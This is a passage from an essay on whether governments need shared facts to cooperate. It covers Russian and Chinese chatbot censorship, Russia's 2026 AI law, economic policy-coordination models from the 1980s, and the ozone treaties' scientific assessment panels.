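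| Death of Alexei Navalny | Gave the date, the official cause and the accusations | Refused | Pointed to a web search |
| Russia's political system | "Authoritarian or hybrid" | Refused | Not reported |

Meduza, also an independent Russian outlet, called the exercise "by no means scientific". Here too, DeepSeek's responses varied by language. It refused to discuss Tiananmen in Chinese, English and three other languages but answered in Russian and Arabic.

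Asmolov cites this test as evidence of reciprocal censorship, in which Chinese models restrict discussion of Russian politics and Russian models restrict discussion of China. The published answers do not support the claim about Chinese models, because DeepSeek answered the Russian questions at length. They only partly support the claim about Russian models, because GigaChat did discuss Taiwan.

Refusals also fit awkwardly with the final step of his argument, because a chatbot that declines to discuss Navalny has not certified anything about him. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia's Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024) reported a company representative's explanation that avoiding an answer was safest, since a wrong one would probably get the assistants banned. The council, which advises President Putin on human rights, was unhappy with the refusals and wanted official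 facts, which the company was reluctant to supply. One council member, the technology entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov, said that a child "should have only one answer".

Control over the chatbots has also been patchy. Meduza's *'Commitment to providing facts without bias'* (2025) found that GigaChat was recommending news outlets that the Russian authorities had labelled "foreign agents" or "undesirable", including Meduza. After a pro-war blogger noticed and journalists followed up, the chatbot recommended only state-controlled media.

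GigaChat's refusals in the Meduza test repeat the same stock sentences, which suggests that a separate filter produced them. *Iva’s Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, describes a small test that also suggests this. Iva ran GigaChat 3 directly, outside Sberbank's own service, and asked it 21 questions that are sensitive in Russia. In Russian, it refused three and gave a pro-Russian slant to three. China's Qwen, asked 21 questions sensitive in China, slanted 19 of its answers towards the Communist Party. The sample is tiny, and another AI model judged the answers. But if the censorship is mostly in a filter, a foreign government that runs its own copy of GigaChat could leave the filter out.

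By 2026 a Russian chatbot was answering at least one question about the war. On July 21, Russia Matters (2026) asked five countries' chatbots the same nine questions, including when the Russia–Ukraine war began. Yandex's assistant Alice, America's Claude and France's Mistral gave February 24, 2022, and China's DeepSeek also said 2022. Ukraine's Lapathoniia said 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, which is the Ukrainian government's position. The answers differ over which event counts as the start, and on this question the outlier was a democracy's national system.

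### A law instead of a ban

Asmolov wrote that the Russian government had begun drafting a ban on Western models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Andrew Osborn of Reuters had reported in March 2026 that official proposals would allow Moscow to ban or restrict foreign AI tools that broke new rules. By the time Asmolov's article appeared in July, the government had revised its proposals. Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the revised bill did not provide for banning foreign models, and that experts had warned a ban would shut down Russian services built on DeepSeek and other foreign models.

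Western chatbots are still hard to reach from Russia, partly because their makers restrict access. OpenAI had long refused connections from Russian addresses, according to androidinsider.ru's *Что стало с приложением ChatGPT на Android после блокировки в России* (2026). In early September 2026, connections began to fail before they reached OpenAI's servers, but the Russian regulator had not confirmed a block. BFM.ru's *Сайт нейросети ChatGPT перестал открываться в России* (2026) reported that access returned within hours.

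The law that Putin signed in July 2026 creates two categories of approved Russian model, "sovereign" and "national". National models may include foreign open-source components. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) reported that the government may require state information systems and other sensitive sectors to use only approved models. The rules on approved models apply from March 1, 2027, but systems already in use are exempt until September 2032 if they keep their data in Russia.

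To get either status, a model must conform to Russian law and to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes the planned test, which the digital ministry is drafting with the FSB, the domestic security service. Developers would disclose their filters, laboratories would examine the model's answers and try to get around its safeguards, and the ministry would decide. Officials also want to turn the list of values into a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. The government had not adopted these rules by October 2, 2026. If the benchmark counts a refusal as a failure, developers will have to replace their stock refusals with official answers, and Russian models will start to do what Asmolov fears.

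Even then, the models would be partly Chinese. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro from the parameters of Alibaba's Qwen, and two other large Russian developers also build on Qwen. Yandex's model may answer some questions about Chinese politics as Qwen does, unless further training changed those answers.

### Do officials rely on these systems?

A national model can shape a government's facts only if people in government use it. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in November 2025 that Putin does not use AI himself but officials who work for him do, according to Reuters' *Kremlin says Vladimir Putin does not use AI himself* (2025). TASS (2026) reported that GigaChat collected and processed the public's questions for Putin's live broadcast that December. Sorting questions is very different from establishing facts, but it can affect which complaints a president hears.

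For other work, officials seem to prefer foreign systems. Leonid Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes a December 2025 meeting at which Ashmanov warned Putin that officials were using Western models for daily tasks and would leak state secrets. Ashmanov campaigns for digital sovereignty, so he has an interest in raising this concern. But *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) describes leaked documents suggesting that even the FSB planned to use American companies' AI, in a system that would combine media monitoring with restricted databases. The contractor never delivered the system.

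This is the weakest part of Asmolov's argument as it applies to governments. Until the purchasing rules take effect, a Russian official may be getting background information from the same American model as a counterpart in Berlin. The reports also cover only the presidential staff, officials in general and a security service, not a foreign ministry, a negotiating delegation or a mission to the United Nations, so they do not show that diplomats get facts from chatbots.

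Diplomats also work from instructions. The Russian Foreign Ministry had a position on the invasion of Ukraine before GigaChat was available. A national model would more plausibly influence matters on which a ministry has no settled position, such as the history of a minor dispute or the other side's past offers, where nobody may think to check the answer. It could also make it harder for a government to sign an agreement that assumes one account of an event if its citizens have encountered only another.

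### Sorting claims instead of ruling on them

Asmolov proposes that people stop using AI as a judge. Instead, a model would separate verifiable claims from contested interpretations and from the assumptions beneath them, and show how the matter looks from several viewpoints. Developers could train models to represent disagreement this way, or design interfaces that present a debate between recognisable positions. He thinks an authoritarian government would find such a system harder to take over, because it doesn't give a single verdict.

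If asked when Russia's war against Ukraine began, the system could list the seizure of Crimea in 2014 and the full-scale invasion in 2022 as verified events, and explain that governments disagree about which one began the war. A Ukrainian and a French official would then see that their chatbots had given different years but did not disagree about what happened.

Asmolov points to existing projects with some of these features. Community Notes, on the social network X, adds context to posts and considers whether the people who found a note helpful usually hold different views. Polis, an online consultation tool, maps where participants agree and disagree. Neither project does what he proposes, which he calls "largely untested".

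A system that displays every view risks treating settled facts as opinions. A commentary in the Kyiv Independent makes this complaint about Western chatbots and says that giving "both sides" serves Russian information warfare. When Holod asked DeepSeek who started the war in Ukraine, the chatbot described the full-scale invasion as part of how Ukraine and most other countries see the matter, then gave Russia's claim that it was responding to threats. This presented the invasion itself as an opinion, when only Russia's reasons for it are open to argument.

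Asmolov insists that not all claims are equally valid, and his separate category for verifiable claims would include the invasion. But he admits that telling legitimate disagreement from bad-faith falsehood is a key challenge, as it already is for fact-checkers. When Russian forces killed civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha in 2022, the Kremlin claimed that the massacre had been staged, so someone has to decide whether to class the killings as verified or contested.

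The remedy would help negotiators with part of the problem. If the Aegean delegations looked at one such display together, each would learn what the other had been told about the nitrogen, and which stations, years and model of the currents each estimate was based on. Experts could then work on those differences. But the display would still show two figures, and neither government would have reason to think the other had accepted either one.

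A shared record with a column for verified claims needs a rule for what goes in it. If both sides must accept a claim, the Russian government can keep the Bucha killings out for as long as it likes. If outside experts decide, the government can reject them and cite its existing fact-checking network against them.

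## Economic coordination between governments that trusted different models

Governments can strike a bargain without first agreeing on a record of verified facts, and in the 1980s economists calculated what might happen when they do. The finance ministers of the big industrial countries were trying to coordinate interest rates and budgets. When one country expands its money supply or public spending, some of the effect spreads abroad through trade and exchange rates, and a government acting alone has no reason to take that into account. Most economists therefore concluded that governments would all gain by adjusting their policies jointly, but they assumed that every government knew how the world economy worked.

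Economists disagreed about the effects of economic policies. *Obstacles to International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination* (Frankel, 1988) reports an exercise at the Brookings Institution, a research centre in Washington, in which the teams behind twelve leading models of the world economy simulated the same policy changes. These models were sets of numerical equations, not AI systems. When the United States expanded its money supply by 4 percent in the simulations, its output in the second year rose by 0.1 percent in one model and 3 percent in another. The US current account, roughly the trade balance, worsened in eight of eleven models and improved in three. So the United States and Germany could agree that Germany should help the US trade balance but, if they trusted different models, disagree about whether Germany should loosen or tighten its monetary policy.

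Frankel argues that to bargain sensibly, a government has to know where its economy stands, how much it cares about each of its goals, and what each policy does. The second is a matter of preference, while the other two are factual. Even the state of the economy is uncertain. When the preliminary American estimate showed no growth, there was an 18 percent chance that the final figure would exceed 2 percent. Most of his study, and most of the argument that followed, was about what policies do.

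### A thousand bargains

In *International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination When Policymakers Do Not Agree on the True Model*, Frankel and Rockett (1988) used ten models. For each case, they chose one model to represent what the US government believed, one for what the other industrial countries (treated as a single government) believed, and one for the truth. Any model could fill any role, which makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cases.

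In each case they calculated the policy each government would choose on its own, given the other's policy. Then they worked out the deal the two would reach by bargaining, with each judging the deal by its own model. Finally they ran the deal through the model treated as true. The United States gained in 546 cases, lost in 321 and saw no effect in 133. The other countries gained in 539, lost in 327 and saw no effect in 134.

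The count slightly overstates the benefits of coordination, because in 100 of the cases the American model is also the true one, so the United States cannot lose. It may have gained in as few as 446 of the other 900. When the governments could bargain over public spending as well as monetary policy, the United States gained in 494 of the 1,000 cases and the other countries in 477.

These losses can occur even without conflicting interests. Frankel had earlier applied the method to a single country's monetary and fiscal authorities, which had the same goals and differed only over the model. Bargaining raised welfare in 819 of 1,210 cases and left it unchanged or lower in the rest, about a third.

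### How both sides can sign and both can lose

Governments that trust different models can still reach agreements. Before the talks, each has already chosen the policy it thinks best for itself, so a small change in that policy makes it almost no worse off by its own estimate. A small change in its partner's policy may benefit it much more. The two can therefore exchange small changes that each expects to benefit from, even if neither understands why the other accepted.

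*International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination When Policy-Makers Disagree on the Model* (Frankel and Rockett, 1986), an earlier version with eight models, includes an example in which the US government trusts the Federal Reserve's model and its partners trust the model of the OECD, the organisation of industrial countries. Both would like to expand their money supplies further, but each fears that doing so alone would worsen its current account. They agree to expand together, the United States by 0.36 percent and the partners by 1.59 percent. Based on the Federal Reserve's model, the Americans expect about 0.14 percent more output and almost no worsening of their current account.

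Now suppose that the true model is the Liverpool model, a British model built by Patrick Minford. In it, each 1 percent that the partners add to their money supply raises American output by 0.4 percent, while in the Federal Reserve's model the effect is zero. American output would then have been well above the government's target before the talks began. The deal pushes it up by another 0.6 percent and worsens the current account by about 0.1 percent of national product. Both the United States and its partners lose, and they also lose if either of two other models is the true one.

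This example has an unrealistic starting point. The Brookings teams simulated a 4 percent change in the money supply, and Frankel and Rockett scaled the results up in proportion, so the partners in this case had already expanded their money supply by nearly half before negotiating. Any finance minister would have noticed that something was wrong. The totals also count every model as equally likely to be true. They are best read as proof that mutually harmful deals are easy to construct, rather than as an estimate of how often real deals fail.

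Still, the main result doesn't depend on the exact totals. Two governments can sign an agreement without sharing facts, but then they have no assurance that it will do any good. The Aegean delegations could use different models of the currents, both accept a plan to cut nitrogen, and both end up paying to clean the wrong rivers.

### Sharing a model, or admitting doubt

An obvious remedy is for the governments to use the same model. Frankel tried this by having both adopt an average of the ten. The results depend on what one compares them with:

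| What the governments do | Compared with | US gains | US losses | Others' gains | Others' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain, each trusting its own model | Acting alone on the same models | 546 | 321 | 539 | 327 |
| Adopt the average model but act alone | Acting alone on their own models | 568 | 432 | 513 | 487 |
| Adopt the average model and bargain | Acting alone on their own models | 563 | 437 | 511 | 489 |
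| Bargain, both already using the average model | Acting alone on the average model | 200 | 800 | 600 | 400 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from averaging, which tends to bring a government's estimates closer to the truth. Bargaining added no further benefit. Once both governments used the average model, they shared a factual baseline, but it was inaccurate, and a bargain made the United States worse off under eight of the ten models that might have been true.

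Frankel also calculated what a government would gain by finding the right model and changing its own policies. If the United States trusted one of the models while the OECD's was true, correcting the mistake could be worth 1.9 percent of national product. Coordination between two governments that both had the right model almost always added less than that kind of correction. He concluded that ministers might gain more by comparing their beliefs than by telling each other what to do.

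Ghosh and Masson (1988), in *International Policy Coordination in a World with Model Uncertainty*, were more hopeful. In their analysis, governments know they cannot be sure which model is true. Each government weighs a range of possible values for the parameters of one small model of the world economy, rather than relying on fixed values. In this setting, uncertainty gives governments an additional reason to coordinate.

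Frankel replied that this works only if governments assign the right, and therefore the same, probabilities to the competing models. If they don't, a minister may be pleased with a deal "even if he is actually ruining the economy". His objection is sound, but it doesn't rule out the weaker possibility that governments start with poor estimates and improve them.

*Model Uncertainty, Learning, and the Gains from Coordination*, an International Monetary Fund working paper from the same year, compares governments that revise their models as they watch the economy with governments that don't. When governments didn't learn and trusted the wrong model, any active policy could cause large losses, and they might have done best to fix their money targets and let exchange rates float. When they did learn, coordinated policy did better than either separate policies or fixed money targets. Frankel and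 Rockett's governments never learn because they blame every disappointing result on bad luck.

So governments may not need shared facts at first if they can later agree on what the results mean, but that agreement isn't guaranteed either. Hefeker and Neugart (2019), in *Policy Coordination under Model Disagreement and Uncertainty*, cite work in which people all reason correctly but continue to disagree because they interpret the same signals differently. They point to the difference between German and French views of public spending, which has persisted through decades of common experience.

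### Accepting only deals that pass both tests

Gerald Holtham and Andrew Hughes Hallett also used ten of the Brookings models in *International Policy Cooperation and Model Uncertainty*. They had governments choose the model and the policies together, and found that coordination succeeded more often. They also argued against counting bargains in which one government expects its partner to lose, because the partner will abandon the deal when the losses appear.

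Frankel thought the reasoning was inconsistent with the rest of the exercise, because if governments never revise their models, a partner that believes in the deal today will still believe in it after a bad year. But the rule may be worth following for a different reason. A deal that looks good for both sides under both models has passed four checks instead of two, so it is less likely to depend on a quirk of one model.

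Critics asked to see all 1,000 cases to find out whether counting only such "strong" bargains would improve the results. *A Note on Internationally Coordinated Policy Packages Intended to be Robust* released the results and reported that it did. Fewer deals pass this stricter test, and some of the deals that fail it would have been beneficial.

The rule requires less than a shared factual baseline, since each government can keep its own model as long as it shows the other what that model predicts. Two ministries with different national AI systems would run a draft agreement through both and compare the forecasts before signing. This only works if both systems are open enough to allow it and neither government has tuned its own to favour its negotiating position.

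### Avoiding a disaster when nobody knows the threshold

In all these calculations the governments disagree. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied people who had the same information and still might not cooperate. In laboratory experiments published in 2012 and 2014, groups of ten players decided how much of their own money to contribute to preventing a disaster that would cost all of them. The players could first discuss a target and make pledges, but the pledges were not binding.

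In a simplified version with invented numbers, ten players have €20 each, and each will lose €15 unless the group pays at least €100 into a common pot. If the other nine have each paid €10, the tenth does better to pay €10 than to lose €15. Everyone paying €10 is therefore a stable outcome. Nobody paying is also stable, as in the two-country game, because no player can reach €100 alone.

If the sum needed is equally likely to be anywhere between €50 and €150, an extra euro reduces the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point. That reduction is worth €1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the player who pays, so each player does better by keeping the euro. In general, if the possible sums span €*R*, an extra euro is worth 15/*R* euros to the payer, so it pays for itself only when *R* is below 15.

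The players behaved much as this reasoning predicts. In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment, groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the disaster. When players were told only a wide range for the threshold, cooperation collapsed and the groups failed. Uncertainty about the disaster's cost did little harm when the threshold was known. In 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found a dividing line, below which groups often succeeded and above which they almost always crossed the threshold.

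Players in a laboratory risk a few euros over an hour or so, while governments would risk far more over decades, so we can learn little about diplomacy from the exact position of the line. The contrast between the groups is more informative. Those that failed had a shared factual baseline, and it was common knowledge because every player had received the same instructions, but it was too vague to give anyone a reason to pay. An expert panel whose members agree only that a limit lies somewhere in a wide range may therefore not change what governments do, even if every government accepts the finding. Narrowing the range can matter as much as getting it accepted. Many problems, including most in economics, have no sharp threshold, and for those more precise science would not produce this effect.

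### Agreeing before anyone knows who loses

Some scholars argue that uncertainty can also help governments reach agreement, because negotiators who cannot tell how a rule will affect their own country have a reason to prefer one that would be tolerable whichever side they end up on. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this the "veil of uncertainty" in their work on constitutions, and in 1989 the political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to international agreements.

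Suppose a treaty would cost each of two countries 4 and bring total benefits of 12, with 10 going to one country and 2 to the other. If neither knows which share it will get, each expects 6 on average, a net gain of 2, and signs. If scientists first establish who gets what, the country that gets 2 will refuse unless the other compensates it. Seong-lin Na and Hyun Song Shin formalized this argument in a 1998 model of environmental agreements, in which countries did better by negotiating before they learned how the costs and benefits would be distributed than by waiting.

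The argument applies to uncertainty about who wins, not to uncertainty about the size of the problem. Charles Kolstad examined the second kind in 2007, with every country equally unsure about the costs and benefits of cutting pollution, and found that this uncertainty alone reduced the number of countries that would join an agreement. Learning more could increase or reduce that number, depending on the circumstances. His result fits better with the threshold experiments than with Na and Shin's result.

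Hefeker and Neugart found that uncertainty can also help governments cooperate when they disagree about how their policies affect each other. Each government in their model wants to keep its economy close to a target, and its expected loss includes the variance of the spillover from abroad multiplied by the square of the partner's policy. That term is the same whether a government thinks the partner's spending helps or hurts. If the variance is large, both will want the other to hold back, so they can agree on restraint without agreeing on the economics. The more they disagree, the more uncertainty this requires. Uncertainty about the effects of a government's policies at home has the opposite effect, because it makes each government cautious anyway and leaves less to negotiate.

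In Na and Shin's case, the agreement depends on nobody knowing who will lose. A government that suspects its partner has a better private forecast has reason to wonder why the partner wants to sign. If the Aegean delegations agreed to share the cost of cleaning the sea before anyone had measured the pollution in the rivers, Greece would want to know whether a Turkish ministry, or its AI system, had already worked out which country would lose from the deal.

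## The ozone agreements and their assessment panels

Governments began acting to protect the ozone layer before they had settled all the facts, although the ozone treaties are usually cited as a case of settling the facts first. Ozone is a form of oxygen that gathers mainly between 15 and 35 kilometres up and absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in most spray cans and refrigerators at the time, would destroy it. CFCs don't break down near the ground, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

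Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone, so governments had only calculations to argue about.

### From national reports to a joint one

In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that steady CFC emissions would eventually destroy 16.5 percent of the ozone layer. It lowered the estimate to between 5 and 9 percent in 1982 and to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984, mostly because chemists had remeasured key reactions. A British government report of 1979 relied on similar models but stressed their uncertainty and concluded there was no need to hurry. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, while Britain and France, which had large CFC producers, resisted cuts. Each side could quote a report in its favour. Meanwhile, new uses for CFCs pushed world production past its earlier peak by 1984.

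Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, led an effort to replace these reports with a single one. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) published it in early 1986 as *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, with NASA and several other American, European and UN bodies as sponsors. About 150 scientists from 11 countries contributed, so a European government that disputed the findings now had to contradict some of its own scientists. The scientists reported that atmospheric concentrations of the two main CFCs had nearly doubled in ten years, and that emissions at the 1980 rate would eventually cut ozone by up to about 9 percent.

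Modellers still disagreed about how much a given cut in CFCs would help. In April 1987 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) brought them to Würzburg in West Germany and had them run their models on the same emission scenarios. The results were close, because much of the earlier disagreement had come from different guesses about future emissions. The economists at Brookings ran a similar exercise around the same time, and their models differed even on whether some effects were positive or negative.

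### The hole that no model had predicted

In March 1985, before the joint report was published, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and data sharing but not to any cuts. Two months later Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 percent within a decade. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists offered rival explanations, including chlorine, solar activity and changing winds.

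The negotiators at Montreal left the Antarctic ozone hole out of their calculations because its cause was still unsettled. On September 16, 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which called for halving the production and consumption of five CFCs by the end of the century. Two weeks later, researchers who had flown instruments into the hole from southern Chile announced that ozone was lowest where a reactive form of chlorine was highest.

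The evidence from the rest of the world came from the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists convened by NASA under Watson. A satellite had shown much larger losses than the stations on the ground, and the panel found that sunlight had damaged one of the satellite's parts, causing its readings to drift. After recalibrating the satellite and re-analysing the station records, the panel reported in March 1988 that ozone over the northern mid-latitudes had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent between 1969 and 1986, more than natural variation could explain. It also concluded that CFCs were mainly responsible for the Antarctic hole. Nine days later DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 the parties to the Protocol agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries to 1996.

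### How the three panels work

Article 6 of the Protocol requires the parties to review its controls at least every four years, using information from expert panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the atmosphere. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies how extra ultraviolet light affects health, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel looks at substitutes, their cost and requests for exemptions. Its May 2026 progress report, TEAP (2026), lists 21 members from 12 countries, including China, India and Brazil.

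Governments choose the questions and suggest experts, but they don't write the answers. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), published by NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, describes this process for the science panel's tenth assessment. The parties adopted a list of topics in 2019. About 230 scientists from 30 countries then wrote and reviewed four drafts, and more than 100 reviewers sent over 3,500 comments. In July 2022, 74 authors, reviewers and invited experts met in Geneva and approved the executive summary line by line. In the climate panel, the IPCC, government delegates approve the wording. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the ozone parties get their legitimacy from setting the questions, and leave the text to scientists to protect its credibility.

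The Protocol also lets the parties use the assessments to tighten the schedule for a substance already on the treaty's list, and the change binds every member without new ratification. Adding a substance takes an amendment, which each country has to ratify. For example, the panels issued a special report in 1992 on methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to fumigate soil. The parties added it to the treaty that year and agreed in 1995 to phase it out.

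Of the ten major science assessments that NOAA lists, five came out the year before the parties tightened the rules. This timing is weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because the parties schedule the reports to arrive before they decide. After the assessments of 2002, 2010 and 2018, the parties did not tighten the rules before the next one appeared, and in 1997 they acted without a new assessment.

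### Who drove the outcome

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, argues that an epistemic community, a network of experts with shared beliefs and aims, affected the timing and strictness of the ozone rules. Atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence and took it to governments and CFC makers. In his account, they had the most effect through the United States and DuPont, because once those two had acted, other governments and firms faced a different situation.

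The community's membership is a problem for this argument. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the network as Haas described it, includes Rowland, Molina, Watson and Farman, but also Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and John Negroponte, his superior at the State Department. Haas expected experts to gain influence by taking up official posts, so he could reasonably count officials who shared their views as members. But if the community includes the negotiator, its influence on the American position is to be expected.

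Karen Litfin, another political scientist, thought the experts' influence depended on how they presented incomplete knowledge. India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct*, a review of her 1994 book *Ozone Discourses*, contrasts her emphasis on framing and interpretation with the epistemic-community approach, which she thought was incomplete. In her account, analysts at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and elsewhere acted as brokers between scientists and politicians. They shifted attention from the percentage of ozone lost, which had swung between 2 and 16.5, to the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere, which was rising and easy to calculate. Because CFCs last for decades, emissions would have had to fall by about 85 percent just to keep the amount of chlorine from growing.

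The dates fit Litfin's account well. The parties signed at Montreal before anyone had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole or produced an accepted measurement of ozone loss elsewhere. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, told the US Senate that his task had been to negotiate a treaty on chemicals "suspected of depleting" the ozone layer. Morris (2021), in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied the Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, adds a legal cause, a petition by the environmental lawyer Alan Miller that compelled the EPA to plan for ozone protection well before the science was certain.

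None of this refutes Haas, because the experts he describes were arguing for early action. The two scholars disagree about whether those experts succeeded through their contacts or through how they framed the question, and a sequence of dates can't show which explanation is right.

Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives industry more weight. He argues that ozone depletion lent itself to a technical solution, which gave great power to the firms that could supply one. He accepts that the usual story, in which regulation forced firms to innovate, is partly true, but thinks it leaves out what the firms did. DuPont, the largest producer, came out in favour of international limits in September 1986, a year before Montreal, and stood to sell the replacements. But it had none ready on a commercial scale, and said it needed regulation to create a market for them. Its support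 for limits came after the joint assessment, and it gave up CFCs within days of the Trends Panel's report. Substitutes help explain why DuPont stopped fighting limits, but the timing suggests that the evidence, or the regulation it made likely, influenced the company first.

Methyl bromide is better evidence for Falkner's argument. The same treaty and panels covered it, and the scientific case was strong enough for the parties to agree on a phase-out. But American strawberry and tomato growers had no substitute they liked, and the United States obtained large exemptions for years after its deadline.

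Trade restrictions are another possible explanation. Article 4 of the Protocol stops members from trading CFCs with countries outside it. Scott Barrett, who ran the threshold experiments with Astrid Dannenberg, has argued that this made the treaty stable, because a country that stayed out would lose its supply and could not profit by taking over production. Almost every country eventually joined, so members rarely had to enforce the ban. Funding also mattered. China and India joined only after the 1990 meeting had created a fund to help poorer countries comply. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's staff, reports that the parties agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund's next three years. These measures explain why membership grew and lasted, but they are less useful for explaining why the first governments accepted a 50 percent cut.

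The American position may have had a simpler cause. In a 1988 analysis, the EPA estimated that even if no other country took part, carrying out the Protocol would bring the United States over a trillion dollars in benefits, mainly from avoided cancer deaths, and cost about $21 billion. In the two-country game about the polluted sea, a country that cuts pollution alone gains nothing. The United States expected to gain regardless of what other countries did, so it did not need common knowledge to act. It did need the science, because the EPA could not have estimated the deaths without it.

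The dates support a limited version of Haas's claim. Governments agreed to the first cuts based on joint predictions, and to the full phase-out after joint measurements had confirmed ozone loss. Shared facts probably made both steps possible, but the case of methyl bromide shows that they were not enough when a powerful industry saw no good alternative.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 countries were reporting that they had ended production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Old foam and refrigerators, which experts call "banks", still leaked it, so emissions should have declined slowly. Instead, emissions began to rise in 2013, according to *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), which the science panel wrote at the parties' request.

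Scientists noticed the increase in CFC-11 emissions through a calculation that doesn't rely on national reports. NOAA's monitoring network and an international one called AGAGE sample the air at remote sites. Suppose, in round numbers, that the atmosphere holds 5,000 gigagrams of CFC-11 (a gigagram is a thousand tonnes) and that sunlight destroys 1.9 percent of it a year, or 95 gigagrams. If the total falls by 0.8 percent, or 40 gigagrams, then 55 must have entered the air that year. If it falls by only 0.5 percent, or 25 gigagrams, then 70 must have entered. The networks measured these two rates of decline in 2002–2012 and 2014–2018. A slightly different estimate of how much sunlight destroys would change both emissions figures but barely change the increase, so the increase is hard to dispute.

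In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues estimated that CFC-11 emissions were 13 gigagrams a year higher in 2014–2016 than in 2002–2012, give or take 5. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north because air mixes slowly across the equator.

Researchers looked for the source using stations near industrial regions, particularly Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju. Concentrations at these stations jump when the wind arrives from a polluting area, and a wind model can trace the air back to its origin. In 2019 a second team attributed much of the rise to eastern China. Chipperfield and colleagues put the region's increase at 7 gigagrams a year, give or take 4, or about 60 percent of the global rise, with a range of 20 to 100 percent. They also concluded that the gas came from new production, probably for foam, and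 not from old banks.

The finding reached China through a panel that included scientists from Chinese institutions, with Bo Yao among its authors and Jianxin Hu among its advisers. This made the finding harder to dismiss as a foreign accusation. China's emissions then dropped, with eastern China releasing 10 gigagrams less in 2019 than its 2014–2017 average. Global emissions fell by 18 gigagrams in a single year.

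Cooling Post's *CFC11 emissions decline after crackdown* links the fall in CFC-11 emissions to enforcement, and the timing of the global drop supports this. But eastern China's emissions of CFC-12, which factories usually make alongside CFC-11, had already fallen suddenly around 2016. Its emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for both, fell around 2017. Some of the illegal production may therefore have stopped before anyone published evidence of it.

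The total extra emissions are less certain than the trend. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the unreported production had added between 120 and 440 gigagrams of emissions by 2019. The low figure assumes that emissions would otherwise have followed their 2002–2012 trend. The high figure assumes that they would have matched the leakage the technology panel expected from the banks. Even 440 gigagrams would delay the recovery of Antarctic ozone by only about three years.

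In this case, shared measurement corrected a national figure without an inspection inside China, because the air carried the evidence to Korea. Facts about AI can't be checked this way, because a company's model leaves no trace that a neighbouring country can sample.

### Where the measurements run out

Even for gases, the check works only near a station. NOAA reported in its 2022 assessment that scientists had found the source region for at least half of the unexpected CFC-11 emissions, but that gaps in monitoring made it impossible to tell whether all of them had stopped. Scientists traced the CFC-11 to China partly because there were stations downwind, and they might have missed a factory in a region without them. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that China's emissions of that gas fell by 72 percent between 2016 and 2024, but that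 about three-quarters of the world's emissions had no identified source.

A finding does not always lead to a correction. The 2022 assessment put global emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a common refrigerant, at up to eight times the expected level. IISD, a research institute that follows the negotiations, called the parties' 2024 talks about this gap among the most heated of that year's meeting, and the dispute continued in 2025. In November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties encouraged members to share data voluntarily and asked the science panel for more analysis.

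The panels' shared assumptions can also be wrong. The Protocol doesn't restrict CFCs and similar gases that factories use up as raw materials, or "feedstocks", because its drafters expected only about 0.5 percent to leak. The parties shared this assumption for decades, but Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) show in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that the leaks are now slowing the recovery.

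The science panel has released the executive summary of its eleventh assessment, and the full report is due at the end of December, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). In its last complete assessment, in 2022, the panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The 2025 Antarctic hole was among the smallest in decades, but Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. At the November meeting, the parties discussed new stations in poorly covered regions, mainly in the Global South. They could not agree on terms for host countries, including liability and data sharing, and took no decision. The terms matter to host countries because a well-placed station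 will also measure their own emissions.

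## One computer model for all delegations: seabed mining and acid rain

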